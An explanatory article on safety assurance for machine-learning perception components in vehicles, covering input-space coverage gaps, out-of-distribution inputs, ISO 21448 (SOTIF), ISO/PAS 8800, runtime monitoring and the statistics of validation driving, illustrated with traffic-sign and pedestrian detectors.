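# How out-of-specification behaviour and gaps in input coverage are handled for machine learning in safety-critical systems

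## What it means for a learned component to be outside its specification

Machine learning builds software from examples. Engineers collect inputs paired with the right answers, and a training procedure adjusts a model, today usually a neural network, until its outputs closely match those answers. These learned components detect pedestrians for cars, find runways for aircraft and screen photographs of the eye for disease. Because their errors can injure people, they fall under safety engineering, a discipline that developed for parts and programs whose intended behaviour someone had written down beforehand.

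A learned component is outside its specification when it receives inputs that its developers never committed to covering, or when it fails to perform as required on inputs that they did commit to covering. Both happen in service because no training set contains every situation that can arise on a road or in a clinic. Someone or something has to detect the problem, and the system has to reach a safe state. Developers then have to find the cause, decide whether to repair the component or narrow its use, and show a reviewer that the result is safe enough to release again.

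### Requirements, an input space and examples

A traffic sign detector for a car receives frames from a camera and, for each frame, outputs labelled boxes around the signs it has found. Its developers can specify how well it should perform. For example, *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), written for the British standards body BSI, gives the requirement that the detector correctly detect stop signs in 95% of the frames in which one stands within 80 metres of the vehicle.

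Nobody can write down what a stop sign looks like in every camera frame. Traffic regulations fix its shape and lettering, but the detector receives an array of pixel values in which the sign may be tiny, tilted or half behind a branch, and no known rule sorts all such arrays correctly. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) makes the same point about pedestrians, a category for which people can state partial rules but need examples for the rest. This difficulty is a large part of why engineers use machine learning. It is also reflected in ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification for AI in road vehicles, which defines an AI model as producing its output "without being completely defined by human knowledge" (quoted in Nolte, Salem and colleagues, 2025, *What's Really Different with AI?*).

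The training examples therefore serve partly as a specification. *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles* (2021) describes training data as an implicit specification for a perception component, though not a mathematically precise one. Salay and Czarnecki do not accept training data as an adequate substitute for a written specification, which covers a potentially infinite set of inputs. A training set covers only the inputs in it and may not represent the others. A neural network usually lacks a specification and is unreadable to engineers, and both problems limit which of the software methods recommended by ISO 26262, the main functional-safety standard for road vehicles, can be used. Weighting each method by how strongly the standard recommends it, Salay and Czarnecki estimated that only about half of the verification and testing methods remain usable for a program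 that engineers can read but have not specified, and about a quarter of the verification methods for one that they have specified but cannot read.

Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, puts the matter in mathematical form, using a detector of no-entry signs for taxiing aircraft. The model is a function *f* from a set of inputs *X* to a set of outputs *Y*. There is also a true function *g*, usually unknown, that gives the right output for every input. Training supplies the value of *g* at a finite number of points, and everywhere else the model generalises. If it does not go on learning in use, it is deterministic: an identical input always gets an identical answer, right or wrong. Chance enters only through which inputs turn up. Pai accordingly defines the probability of failure as

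Pr(f(x) ≠ y) = Σ 1_f(x) · Pr_X(x), summed over all x in X,

where *y* is the correct output, 1_f(x) is 1 if the model gets input *x* wrong and 0 if it gets it right, and Pr_X(x) is the probability that *x* occurs. Suppose a sign detector always misses one wildlife warning and is otherwise perfect. Where that warning makes up one in 10,000 of the signs a car meets, the failure probability is 0.01%. On roads where it makes up one in 200, the probability is 0.5%, fifty times higher, and nothing in the network has changed.

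The input space *X* is the set of inputs for which the developers have specified the component. Hawkins describes it in terms of both real-world conditions and data format. For the sign detector, the conditions might be European roads by day and night with rain up to a stated intensity, and the format might be colour frames of a fixed size from a particular type of camera. A related term, the operational design domain (ODD), refers to the road, weather and speed conditions in which the designers intend the whole vehicle to operate. Usage varies, and Pai applies the term ODD to the description of *X* itself.

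Input coverage is the share of the specified input space that the training data and tests represent. It is never complete for a camera. Hawkins lists six conditions (rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obscuration of the sign and damage to it), each in three or four grades, and requires samples of every viable combination. These give 1,728 combinations, before removing impossible ones or accounting for different signs. An input unlike anything in the training data is an out-of-distribution (OOD) input, whether or not it lies inside the ODD.

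### Three places where a sign detector goes wrong

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) maps the inputs a system could meet as nested regions. W contains every possible input, C is the part of W within the operational design domain (ODD), and M is the part of C that the model captures. M has holes, labelled B. Errors can occur outside C, between C and M, or in the holes, and the paper illustrates each case with a traffic-sign detector.

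A Chinese sign in front of a car built for the European market lies outside C. The developers promised nothing about it, and the safety case (the structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use) doesn't cover it either, because its claims hold only within the ODD. *TSCLIP* (2024) gives the no-overtaking signs of China and America as examples of unusual local patterns. Much smaller differences between countries can also cause errors. Maletzky, Thumfart and Wruß (2021), in *Comparing the Machine Readability of Traffic Sign Pictograms in Austria and Germany*, trained classifiers on synthetic images of 24 types of sign in their German design. The models classified 98.85% of new images of the German design correctly, but accuracy fell to 82.03% on the Austrian versions, which a German driver reads easily. A few signs caused most of the drop, including the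 truck-and-trailer sign, for which accuracy was 1.13%.

The remedy here is to use the car only in the places it was built for and to make sure it can detect when it has left them. Adding Chinese signs to the training data would be a different project, because it would extend the ODD, and the signs are only one of the things outside the current ODD. In another example from Hodge and colleagues, a car designed for American roads and imported to Britain also meets different vehicles, weather and road layouts.

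A rare European sign lies inside C but outside M when the developers have promised to recognise it but have too few pictures of it. In *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving*, Zhao, Qi and colleagues (2026) assembled more than a million images in 454 categories, with an average of nearly 2,300 training images per category. Yet they also formed a test set from categories with fewer than 50 test images each. Because they split every category in the same proportion, those categories have at most about 220 training images. *Benchmarking Nighttime Traffic Sign Recognition with Illumination-Adaptive Detection and Semantic Attribute Reasoning* (2025) reports that signs such as the crossroads warning are also severely under-represented in night-time images, and notes that standard training can then favour common signs at the expense of rare ones.

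This case needs data, either photographs or synthetic images. Some scenes are too expensive or dangerous to photograph in quantity. According to Hodge and colleagues, safety engineers who find a weakly covered area currently refine the requirements or shrink the operational design domain. A better model can make up for some of the missing data. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, CLIP, a model pretrained on pairs of images and text, did well on both rare signs and unfamiliar regions.

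A hole in M is a sign that the model gets wrong even though the training data contain many examples of it. In an example from Hodge and colleagues, the developers chose the training settings that produced the highest overall score, but the resulting model had not learned one particular sign. An overall score can easily hide this, because with 454 equally common signs, a model that always misses one loses only about 0.2 percentage points of accuracy. The models in the Austrian and German experiment made errors of this kind too. Although every type of sign had the same number of images, they got a little over 1% of images wrong in the design they had trained on. They confused mopeds with bicycles, and mistook the no-overtaking sign for the animal-drawn vehicles sign, which lacks the no-overtaking sign's red. (Maletzky and colleagues had deliberately degraded the images, so some of these errors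 may be unavoidable for any model.) More pictures of the same kind are unlikely to help when plenty have already failed. The developers have to change the model's architecture, its training settings, or the rule by which they choose the final model, for instance by setting a minimum score for each sign.

These distinctions are less clear in practice. Hodge and colleagues later list insufficient data among the causes of the holes, which makes it harder to tell a rare sign from an unlearned one. The outer boundary depends on how the developers wrote the ODD. An Austrian sign is outside the ODD of a car sold only in Germany but is a gap in coverage for a car sold across Europe, even though the image and the wrong output are the same in both cases. Anyone diagnosing a missed sign therefore needs the written ODD and a count of the training images as well as the picture.

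The location of an error also affects the chance of catching it on the road. A runtime monitor is a separate function that checks during operation whether the component's input or output can be trusted. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) adds that the monitor triggers a corrective action and that its designers keep it simple so that it is itself reliable. A basic monitor rejects frames that are too dark or too noisy. A more ambitious one measures how far a frame departs from the training data, so it has some chance of flagging a Chinese sign or a rare one, but very little chance of flagging a familiar sign that the model never learned. Hodge and colleagues also count the holes as out-of-distribution, but they use the term more broadly. The detector's own confidence does not solve this problem, since neural networks can be wrong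 with high confidence. A monitor can also raise false alarms, because the system may handle a strange input correctly. Ferreira and colleagues would therefore judge a monitor by how many wrong predictions it catches rather than by how well it spots unusual data, which seems right for a safety function.

### Faults and weaknesses

All three sign errors can occur in a car that is in perfect working order, which makes them weaknesses rather than faults. A fault is a broken part or a mistake in the code, such as a camera with dead pixels or a program that swaps two coordinates. Separate road-vehicle standards cover the two, and ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), keeps them apart by extending ISO 26262 for malfunctions of an AI system and ISO 21448 for weaknesses, which ISO 21448 calls functional insufficiencies.

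The distinction matters for repair. A mechanic can replace a faulty camera with a good one, and a programmer can correct a coding error by making the code match its specification. With a weakness, there is no earlier good state to restore, so a detector that misses a sign because of a weakness will still miss it after a new camera of the same type is fitted.

A weakness can appear even when the car hasn't changed. Maletzky and colleagues also tested a proposed redesign of the Austrian signs, meant to be easier for people to read. Models trained on the current signs fell from 98.89% accuracy to 80.18% on the new ones. If the authorities had put up the new signs, detectors trained on the current ones would have become less accurate.

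Faults and weaknesses get mixed up in the field. A loose camera mounting is a fault, but it gives the detector a blurred, out-of-distribution image. Hodge and colleagues list such hardware and software faults among the causes of shifted data. It makes sense to rule out a fault first, because developers may otherwise retrain the network to tolerate a loose mounting.

### From detection to renewed release

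The ISO/PAS 8800 clause on measures during operation starts with collecting field data, then covers evaluating the risk and choosing countermeasures, and ends with retraining, re-validation, re-approval and re-deployment. Hodge and colleagues add the steps that must happen in the vehicle first. Together they give a seven-step process for a car that has missed a rare warning sign.

1. Detect the problem. A runtime monitor may flag the frame. If it does not, the first notice may be a complaint from a passenger, or a crash.
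2. Respond safely. The car alerts a human operator or falls back to a reduced mode, such as driving slowly. The response has to work before anyone knows why the detector failed.
3. Record the event, with the frames, the detector's output, the software version and the conditions. Without the frames, nobody can later tell a rare sign from a broken camera.
4. Assess it. Developers establish whether there was a fault, where on the map the error lies, how often the sign occurs and what can happen when the car misses it.
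5. Change the design or restrict use. This is the choice between new data, a new model and a smaller ODD. In severe cases, Nolte and colleagues write, a good safety culture demands that the process can ground the fleet until the developers have dealt with the problem.
6. Test again, and over the whole input space, because retraining can make a model worse where it used to be good. When Maletzky and colleagues trained one model on images of every quality, it coped better with badly degraded signs and lost some accuracy on clear ones.
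7. Release the new version, after updating the safety case and having it approved again.

Developers should also use what they learn in step 4 to update the component's requirements. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) notes that ISO/PAS 8800 recommends deriving safety requirements partly from insufficiencies found in operation.

Regulators are starting to expect a process of this sort. On 24 June 2026 the United Nations forum for vehicle regulations adopted its first international rules for fully driverless systems. The rules are based on a safety case and a safety management system, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). A proposal for a parallel global technical regulation, which GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises, adds monitoring and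 reporting after deployment.

The first two steps take seconds, while the other five can take weeks or months. Meanwhile, the rest of the fleet is driving with the same network. Because the network is deterministic, every car that meets the same input will make the same mistake. Developers may therefore have to restrict use at once, before they know what the permanent repair will be.

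## How ISO 21448 treats performance limitations in road vehicles

A car can cause a crash even when nothing in it is broken. If the software of an automatic emergency brake mistakes a road sign for a stopped car and brakes hard on a motorway, the driver behind may hit the braking car. Safety reviewers used to look mainly for faults. Engineers who follow ISO 26262 assume that a car is safe as long as it does what they specified, but that assumption fails in cases like this.

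ISO 21448 (International Organization for Standardization [ISO], 2022) covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), meaning the absence of unreasonable risk from functional insufficiencies. It applies to systems that rely on complex sensors and algorithms to understand their surroundings, at every level of automation from driver assistance (level 1) to a car that drives itself anywhere (level 5). It also covers foreseeable misuse, for instance when a driver switches on a motorway function in a town and the car fails to react to a stop sign. ISO 26262 covers faults, and a separate standard covers cyberattacks.

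ISO 21448 (SOTIF) and ISO 26262 can lead to different verdicts on the same component. Under ISO 26262, engineers rate a hazard by how severe the injury could be, how often the situation arises and how easily people can control it. The lowest-risk combinations are labelled QM (quality management) and need no special safety measures. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* applies both standards to a hands-off driving function. Perception software judges whether the road is suitable, and an incorrect "yes" can lead the driver to let go of the wheel when it is unsafe. The ISO 26262 analysis rated the function QM because the driver remains responsible for the car. The SOTIF analysis found a hazard that could cause severe injuries and that the developers had to assess further.

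### From low sun to an injured pedestrian

Functional insufficiencies come in two kinds. An *insufficiency of specification* is a specification, possibly incomplete, that contributes to hazardous behaviour. ISO's example is an uncommon road sign that the car cannot process because the specification omits it. A *performance insufficiency* is a limit of technical capability that contributes to hazardous behaviour, such as a sensor with too short a range. If the specification includes the rare sign but the car still misses it, the cause is a performance insufficiency. Either kind can go unnoticed until a *triggering condition*, a specific condition of a driving scenario, activates it.

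Older papers use slightly different terms. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2021), the draft that national standards bodies voted on, used "performance limitation" where the final text uses "performance insufficiency". It also described weaknesses as "leading to" hazardous behaviour, which the final text changed to "contributing to". The final wording more easily covers a weakness that causes harm only in combination with another.

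For example, a driverless car may be heading into low winter sun when a pedestrian steps off the kerb ahead. The glare around the pedestrian is the triggering condition. It activates a performance insufficiency in the camera and its detector, which cannot pick out a dark figure against such a bright background, so the detector reports an empty road. ISO calls this wrong report an output insufficiency. If the car also has a lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, it may still find the pedestrian and brake. The camera's weakness is then a multiple-point functional insufficiency, because it causes harm only in combination with a weakness in another element, such as the lidar. If the car relies on the camera alone, the weakness is a single-point functional insufficiency.

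If nothing compensates for the missed detection, the car drives on at full speed, which is hazardous behaviour. This creates a hazard, a potential source of harm. The hazard becomes a hazardous event when conditions allow harm, as they do here with a person in the lane, and harm follows if nobody controls the event. In a car with a supervising driver, the driver should do so, but a second chain of causes can prevent it. The driver may have fallen asleep, which ISO calls indirect misuse, while the camera that monitors the driver has its own weakness and fails to detect this.

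ISO 21448 separates the occurrence of a triggering condition from exposure to scenarios in which the hazard can do harm. Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann (2024) explain in *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* that developers who use exposure to argue for a lower risk must account for the dependence between the two. Suppose the sun is low during 5% of driving time and a pedestrian crosses ahead during 2% of it. If the two were independent, they would coincide 0.1% of the time. But the sun is low at hours when many people walk home from work or school. If pedestrians cross during 6% of driving time at those hours, the two coincide 0.3% of the time, which is three times the estimate that assumes independence.

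Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023), in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, found that neither ISO 21448 nor ISO 26262 defines "hazardous behaviour", although the definitions of hazard, triggering condition and functional insufficiency all depend on it. They propose defining it as behaviour that can lead to a hazard, with "hazard" defined only in terms of harm. Without a shared definition, one team may count every late braking as hazardous behaviour and another only those that end in a collision, and their failure rates will then not be comparable.

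### Known and unknown scenarios

ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios into four areas, according to whether the developers know about each scenario and whether it causes hazardous behaviour. For the pedestrian detector, the areas might contain the following scenarios.

| | Hazardous | Not hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Area 2: a pedestrian against low sun, once the developers have found that the detector fails there | Area 1: a pedestrian in clear daylight, whom the detector finds reliably |
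| **Unknown** | Area 3: a condition that defeats the detector and that nobody has thought of or met | Area 4: an untried situation that the car would handle well |

Analysis and testing move scenarios from area 3 to area 2, and a successful repair moves them to area 1. Developers have to reduce the risk from areas 2 and 3 to an acceptable level, but they do not have to eliminate every scenario in either area. The size of an area represents the number of scenarios in it, not their combined risk, so a thousand near-impossible scenarios may carry less risk than a single common one.

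An "unknown" condition can be one that nobody has identified, one that the developers know about but have not tried on the system, or a combination of known conditions whose joint effect is unknown, such as heavy traffic together with partly hidden vehicles. Adee (2023) draws these distinctions in *Model Based System Analysis Techniques to Determine Propagation Paths of Functional Insufficiencies*, a doctoral thesis written at the car supplier Bosch.

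These areas correspond only roughly to machine learning terms. *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), which describes the standard's forerunner, gives out-of-distribution inputs as an example of the unknown hazardous area and inputs from outside the ODD as an example of the known one. However, developers who deliberately left snow out of the training data know that snowy images are out of distribution. A network's failure to learn a road sign despite plenty of examples can also stay unknown for years, even though the sign is in the middle of the distribution.

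### The process from specification to operation

Clauses 5 to 13 of the standard each describe activities and end with a list of work products, the documents that developers must be able to show. In clause 5, developers specify the function and its design, including known weaknesses and countermeasures. A reviewer can check this specification to see whether it records, for example, that the camera performs poorly in glare.

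In clause 6, the developers list hazardous behaviours of the vehicle and assess whether each resulting hazard could cause harm and whether people could generally control it. They may drop a behaviour only if every resulting hazard is harmless or generally controllable. They do not consider exposure at this stage. Putze and colleagues call the scheme a step back from the finer grades of ISO 26262 and find no explanation for the change. However, the scheme keeps hazards in the analysis that ISO 26262 would drop, as the hands-off example shows, though it leaves reviewers with a long list that is not ranked by importance.

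For every behaviour that remains, the developers set an acceptance criterion, the level of residual risk that they will treat as reasonable. ISO 21448 offers several principles for choosing one:

- *Globally at least as good*, known by its French initials GAMAB: the new system is no riskier than comparable existing ones.
- *Positive risk balance*: the system prevents more harm than it causes.
- *As low as reasonably practicable* (ALARP): the developers go on reducing the risk until further measures are no longer practicable.
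- *Minimal endogenous mortality* (MEM): the added risk stays small next to the lowest natural death rate of any age group.

An annex applies this to the emergency brake. As Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, summarise the example, the brake must not intervene wrongly more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions. Developers divide the distance that all vehicles cover in a year by the number of such collisions, and the result is the average distance that must lie between two false interventions. This is strict, since most false braking hits nobody. The annex therefore lets developers work backwards from harm to behaviour with

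R_HB = A_H / (P(E|HB) · P(C|E) · P(S|C)),

where A_H is the acceptable rate of harm and R_HB the tolerable rate of the hazardous behaviour. The three probabilities are those of being in a dangerous situation when the behaviour occurs, of nobody controlling it, and of an injury of the given severity. Suppose one injury per 100 million kilometres is acceptable. If a car follows closely behind in one false braking out of ten, its driver fails to react in one case out of five, and half of those crashes injure someone, then the product is 0.01 and one false braking per million kilometres is tolerable.

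Putze and colleagues find this formula too simple for automated driving. Several behaviours can lead to the same injury, but the formula does not add them up. The probabilities also depend on the system. A car that prefers motorways, or that works only in traffic jams, is behind a truck more often than other cars, so developers cannot simply take this probability from general traffic data.

Clause 7 covers the search for triggering conditions. Experts analyse the design and the ODD using methods such as cause trees, which trace a dangerous event back to its possible causes. Adee points out that these trees inherit assumptions from the fault trees used for broken parts: each cause is either present or absent, causes are independent of one another, and a given combination always has the same effect. Glare does not fit these assumptions because it varies in degree, depends on the weather and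 sometimes does no harm. The reviewer gets a list of conditions with a judgement on whether the car's response to each is acceptable. To be acceptable, the average risk must be low and there must be no known scenario that puts particular road users at unreasonable risk. A car with an excellent overall record would therefore fail if its developers knew that it overlooks people in wheelchairs.

If the response is not acceptable, clause 8 offers three main ways to change the function. For low sun, the developers might

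- improve the system, with a better camera, a lidar or software that recognises when the camera is blinded;
- restrict the function, for instance by keeping the car off the road at certain times of day, which Adee lists as a measure against camera blindness;
- hand over authority, either to a driver or to a fallback that brings the car to a safe stop.

Restricting operating hours is quick, but passengers lose the service at those times. Handing control to a driver works only if the driver is ready to take over, and switching to a fallback works only if the car detects the glare. Whichever measure the developers choose, they update the specification and return to clause 5, because the change may create new hazards. A reviewer should be able to trace each unacceptable condition from clause 7 to a measure chosen at this stage.

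The next three clauses deal with testing. Clause 9 covers the test strategy, including validation targets, which are measurable results such as no hazardous behaviour during an endurance run of a stated length. Developers have to justify why their methods and targets suffice. Clause 10 covers known scenarios, first for sensing, planning and actuation separately and then for the whole vehicle. In the example, a reviewer would expect results from drives into low sun with pedestrians at various distances. Clause 11 covers unknown scenarios, using methods such as long-term fleet tests and random variation of scenarios in simulation. The reviewer gets the validation results and an evaluation of the remaining risk.

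Under clause 12, the developers review all these documents, argue that the car has achieved SOTIF and recommend whether to release it. Clause 13, new in the 2022 edition, covers operation, but the developers must define the monitoring process before release. They might record every emergency reaction, every unexpected takeover by a driver and every stop in a minimal risk condition, the state a car adopts when it cannot finish its trip. They also check whether their earlier risk estimate was accurate and whether traffic rules or surroundings have changed. According to *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023), issues found in operation go back into the SOTIF process. Some lead to a recall, as did the behaviour of Waymo's robotaxis around stopped school buses.

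ISO 21448 contains little material specific to machine learning. ISO's introduction to the standard mentions it as a field to which perception errors and poor robustness are particularly relevant, and the 2022 edition's table of hazard sources has a row for AI-based algorithms that was not in the draft. The draft's annex D.2, "Implications for machine learning", is about six pages long. It is informative, so it gives developers of learned components guidance but sets no requirements that a reviewer could enforce. Engineers can still describe these components in the standard's terms. For example, Patel, Jung and Khatun (2025), in *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality*, trace performance insufficiencies to biased or incomplete training data and to networks that handle new events poorly or respond inconsistently to similar inputs. The later ISO/PAS 8800 covers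 the details.

The rest of the standard is also fairly loose. Putze and colleagues note that "shall", which marks a requirement, appears only in the objectives at the start of each clause, and that clauses 6, 7 and 9 allow developers to evaluate every risk qualitatively. Yet the standard carries legal weight. The United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping requires auditors to be competent in ISO 21448, and under German rules for autonomous vehicles, compliance with it is enough for a state-of-the-art safety assessment. How strictly the standard is applied therefore depends largely on the individual auditor.

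### How far a car must drive without a death

An acceptance criterion in the form of a rate raises the question of how much driving would show that a car meets it. Annex C.3 has a formula for this. It assumes that the events follow a Poisson distribution, which means that they occur independently and at a constant average rate. If the true rate is *r* deaths per mile, the probability of driving *n* miles without a death is

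P(0 deaths) = e^(−rn).

Suppose the criterion is fewer than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, about the American rate in 2013. A car that is exactly this dangerous might get through a short test by luck. To have 95% confidence, the developers choose *n* so large that such a car would get through only 5% of the time:

n = −ln(0.05) / r = 2.996 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles.

A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take twelve and a half years to complete the test. If the developers stopped after 10 million miles without a death, they could rule out only rates above 30 deaths per 100 million miles with the same confidence, and that rate is 27 times the criterion.

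ISO 21448 does not prescribe a confidence level, which has a large effect on the test distance. At 99% confidence, the test takes 423 million miles. Betschinske and colleagues write that the standard's example uses 67% and that 99% would take 4.6 times the distance. The factor of 4.6 fits a confidence of 63%, which would take 92 million miles. Developers can therefore shorten the test by two thirds by choosing a lower confidence level, without making the car any safer, so a reviewer should ask for their reasons.

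Even a car twice as safe as the criterion demands has only a 22% chance of passing a test that requires 275 million miles without a death. Developers can plan for this by allowing one death, which raises the required distance to 435 million miles, but they have to decide before the test begins. Betschinske and colleagues explain that extending a test after a failure gives a bad system another chance to pass by luck. If the plan allows no deaths, a death ends the test. Depending on how severe the problem is, the developers may have to modify the car before starting again from zero miles.

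A change to the software has a similar effect even when nothing has gone wrong, because the miles are evidence about the version that was running. Betschinske and colleagues warn that even small changes can shift a system's behaviour so much that earlier results are no longer representative, and it is especially hard to argue that retraining a network is a small change. A fleet that covers two million miles a week would have to run one frozen version for more than two and a half years to complete the test. In that time developers would surely find weaknesses they ought to repair, and each repair would invalidate the evidence gathered so far.

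Developers can avoid some road testing by replaying recorded sensor data through the new software. Betschinske and colleagues accept this if the replay has been validated and only the software has changed. They would still require a full road test after a change of camera, or even of its mounting position, because either can alter what the detector receives. Replay suits an emergency brake, whose false alarms will show up in a recording. It is less suitable for a self-driving car, because if the new version would have slowed down earlier, the recording cannot show how other drivers would have responded.

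Splitting the hazardous behaviour into two factors helps more. An annex to ISO 21448 lets developers estimate separately how often a triggering condition occurs and how often the system fails when it does:

rate of hazardous behaviour = rate of triggering condition × probability of failure given the condition.

Suppose the developers will tolerate one missed pedestrian in low sun per 10 million miles, and traffic data show with 97.5% confidence that such crossings occur at most once in 10,000 miles. The detector may then miss up to one crossing in 1,000. To show with 97.5% confidence that it meets this limit, the developers must test it on about 3,700 crossings without a miss. The two results together give at least 95% confidence. Waiting for that many crossings in ordinary traffic would take about 37 million miles, slightly more than the 30 million needed for a direct test. The developers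 can avoid most of this driving by staging the crossings on a test track or replaying them from recordings. After a software change, they need to repeat only the crossing tests, as long as the new version does not change where and when the car drives. The staged crossings must resemble real ones, and the method works only for conditions that someone has already identified.

### Estimating the risk of unknown scenarios

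The main objection to ISO 21448 is that nobody can tell from the known scenarios how much risk the undiscovered ones pose. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (Birkemeyer, King and Schaefer, 2023) reports that the standard suggests 16 methods for evaluating residual risk but no way to determine the number and probability of hazardous scenarios. The paper reviewed 159 papers on generating test scenarios and concluded that existing techniques do not meet the standard's requirements. The techniques concentrated on moving objects such as vehicles and pedestrians, so tests based on them would often omit low sun.

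Fixing the causes of crashes seen in testing may remove little of the total risk. Suppose 1,000 different conditions each cause one crash per billion miles, which makes one crash per million miles in total. In three million miles of testing, the developers will see about three crashes. If they repair all three causes perfectly, they will have removed 0.3% of the risk.

The crashes they have seen still give some indication of how many causes remain undiscovered. If only three conditions had caused all the crashes, the same test would probably have found two of them, and often one of them twice. Repeated causes suggest that few remain, whereas almost all causes being new suggests that most are still to be found. Betschinske and colleagues describe a related method, which calculates the probability that a scenario type of a given frequency has not yet appeared in the data. But somebody has to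 decide when two crashes have the same cause, and with three crashes the estimate will be very rough.

Long road tests avoid the objection in principle, because a car on the road meets unknown scenarios as often as they occur and nobody needs to list them first. The objection applies mainly to tests built from lists of scenarios, which developers use because road tests would require impractically long distances. Betschinske and colleagues assessed ten methods for reducing the distance and found none that could fully replace road testing. One of the more promising methods extrapolates from near misses, which are far more common than crashes. In earlier studies, it needed much less driving to produce crash rates consistent with accident statistics, though the results depended heavily on how the researchers measured near misses.

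One reply to the objection is to collect better exposure statistics. Reichenbächer and colleagues, two of whom work at Mercedes-Benz, want to collect them from customers' cars because a few test vehicles or roadside cameras cannot represent all traffic. In their design, software breaks each drive into simple actions, such as following or changing lanes, and describes each action with an equation that has a few parameters. The car could then transmit these summaries instead of video, and engineers could calculate how often each kind of scenario occurs and with what speeds and distances. The best way to represent the joint distribution of all these quantities was still an open question in 2024.

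Such statistics would make estimates for areas 1 and 2 much more reliable. They would help less with area 3, because the summaries can only include what fits their categories. The project concentrates on how road users move, so the data would not include glare or a mattress on the road. Putze and colleagues showed that exposure also depends on the system, so figures from cars with human drivers may not apply to a robotaxi that chooses its own routes.

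Adee responds by modelling causes with a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects, with a table of probabilities for each effect given its causes. Unlike a cause tree, it can represent a condition that only sometimes does harm, or weather that affects both the light and the camera. In the thesis, Adee built one for a lidar system that detects vehicles. Experts provided the structure, with occlusion, reflection, weather and truncation (a vehicle only partly in view) as causes of missed vehicles, and the probabilities were estimated from labelled recordings. Statistical tests on the misses were then used to find scenes that deserved a closer look. One example scene shows cars loaded on a trailer and also has labelling errors. After sorting through the candidates, Adee added traffic density to the network as a new triggering condition and repeated the analysis.

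That uncovered an unknown condition with fairly little effort, since the recordings already existed. The network shrinks area 3 in this way but does not measure what remains of it. The method can find a condition only if it occurs in the recordings, and somebody has to label the data. Adee lists rare events and the difficulty of arguing completeness among its limitations. Adee also distinguishes between not knowing enough about a known factor and not knowing that a factor exists, and concedes that one can never rule out the second for automated driving.

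Field monitoring is the only approach that samples the unknown scenarios themselves, at the rate customers meet them. A large fleet can cover in months the distance that would take a test programme decades. Monitoring can also show that the estimate at release was too optimistic. However, the public bears the risk in the meantime. Monitoring that relies on emergency reactions and takeovers will also miss a car that passes close to a pedestrian it never detected, if nobody brakes.

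The objection is therefore largely correct at the time of release. No method in this literature gives a trustworthy figure for the risk of unknown scenarios before a car has driven very long distances. This makes it more important to start with few cars in a narrow ODD and widen it only as the miles accumulate. It also gives reviewers a reason to examine the monitoring plan from clause 13 as closely as the test results.

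### The second edition

ISO marked the 2022 edition of *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* for revision on 14 October 2025. ISO's catalogue shows that a study of the second edition's working draft began on 3 July 2026. The scope is so far the same as in 2022, including the exclusion of faults covered by ISO 26262. The first edition was published 14 months after voting on its draft ended, and the second has not yet reached that vote, so developers will probably work with the 2022 text for some time.

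## A stop-sign detector taken through ISO/PAS 8800

Most of the advice on machine learning in ISO 21448 is in an annex that sets no requirements. ISO/PAS 8800 builds on that annex and makes part of the advice binding on anyone who claims to follow ISO/PAS 8800. According to its introduction, it adds a model of how AI errors arise, a safety lifecycle for AI systems, a method for deriving their safety requirements, and guidance on data, testing, safety analysis and operation. It also applies to components that ISO 21448 does not cover because they do not interpret their surroundings, such as an engine controller that uses AI to optimise performance.

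ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 26262 each cover part of a typical perception system. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) explains that an AI system may contain a trained model along with ordinary code that prepares its inputs. The model falls under ISO/PAS 8800, while the ordinary code remains under ISO 26262. The vehicle's developers carry out hazard analysis under the older standards, not ISO/PAS 8800, and give the resulting safety requirements to the team that builds the AI system.

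### What the AI team must report

ISO/PAS 8800 also makes information flow in the other direction. It calls the larger system around the AI system, such as the vehicle, the *encompassing system*. According to Hawkins, the AI team must identify two cases and report them to the encompassing system's developers:

- the AI system does not fully conform to its safety requirements;
- the AI system fulfils them for only a limited part of the input space.

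Suppose a detector has to find stop signs in 95% of frames. If it finds 93% whatever the weather, the vehicle's developers can't make up the shortfall by avoiding particular conditions. They need a second source of information about stop signs, or they have to work out whether the car could be safe with 93%. If the detector finds 99% in clear air and almost none in dense fog, they can keep the car out of dense fog, but only if the AI team has told them about the problem.

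Skoglund and colleagues give three reasons why an AI system may be unable to meet its requirements: suitable data are hard to find, the model generalises poorly to new conditions, or there is too little evidence that it complies. On this view, a team that has hardly tested its detector in heavy rain has a lack of evidence to report, even if it has never seen the detector fail in those conditions.

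The output is a record of *known insufficiencies*, in which the developers list each weakness and the subdomain, or part of the input space, where it appears. The subdomain makes the record useful to people who know nothing about neural networks. A vehicle engineer can turn "misses stop signs when visibility is below 350 metres" into an operating limit, but "misses some stop signs" is too vague to use this way.

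### From missed signs to a score for the network

Hawkins's example for BSI follows a stop-sign detector through one pass of this process. The detector is the main channel for road signs in an automated car that also has other sources of information. A separate decision component combines the detector's output with these other sources and controls the vehicle.

Hawkins calls the real-world side of the input space *semantic* and the data-format side *syntactic*. Developers describe the semantic side with an ODD specification that follows ISO 34503. They fill in both sides gradually, as they learn which environmental features affect the detector and as they choose the camera.

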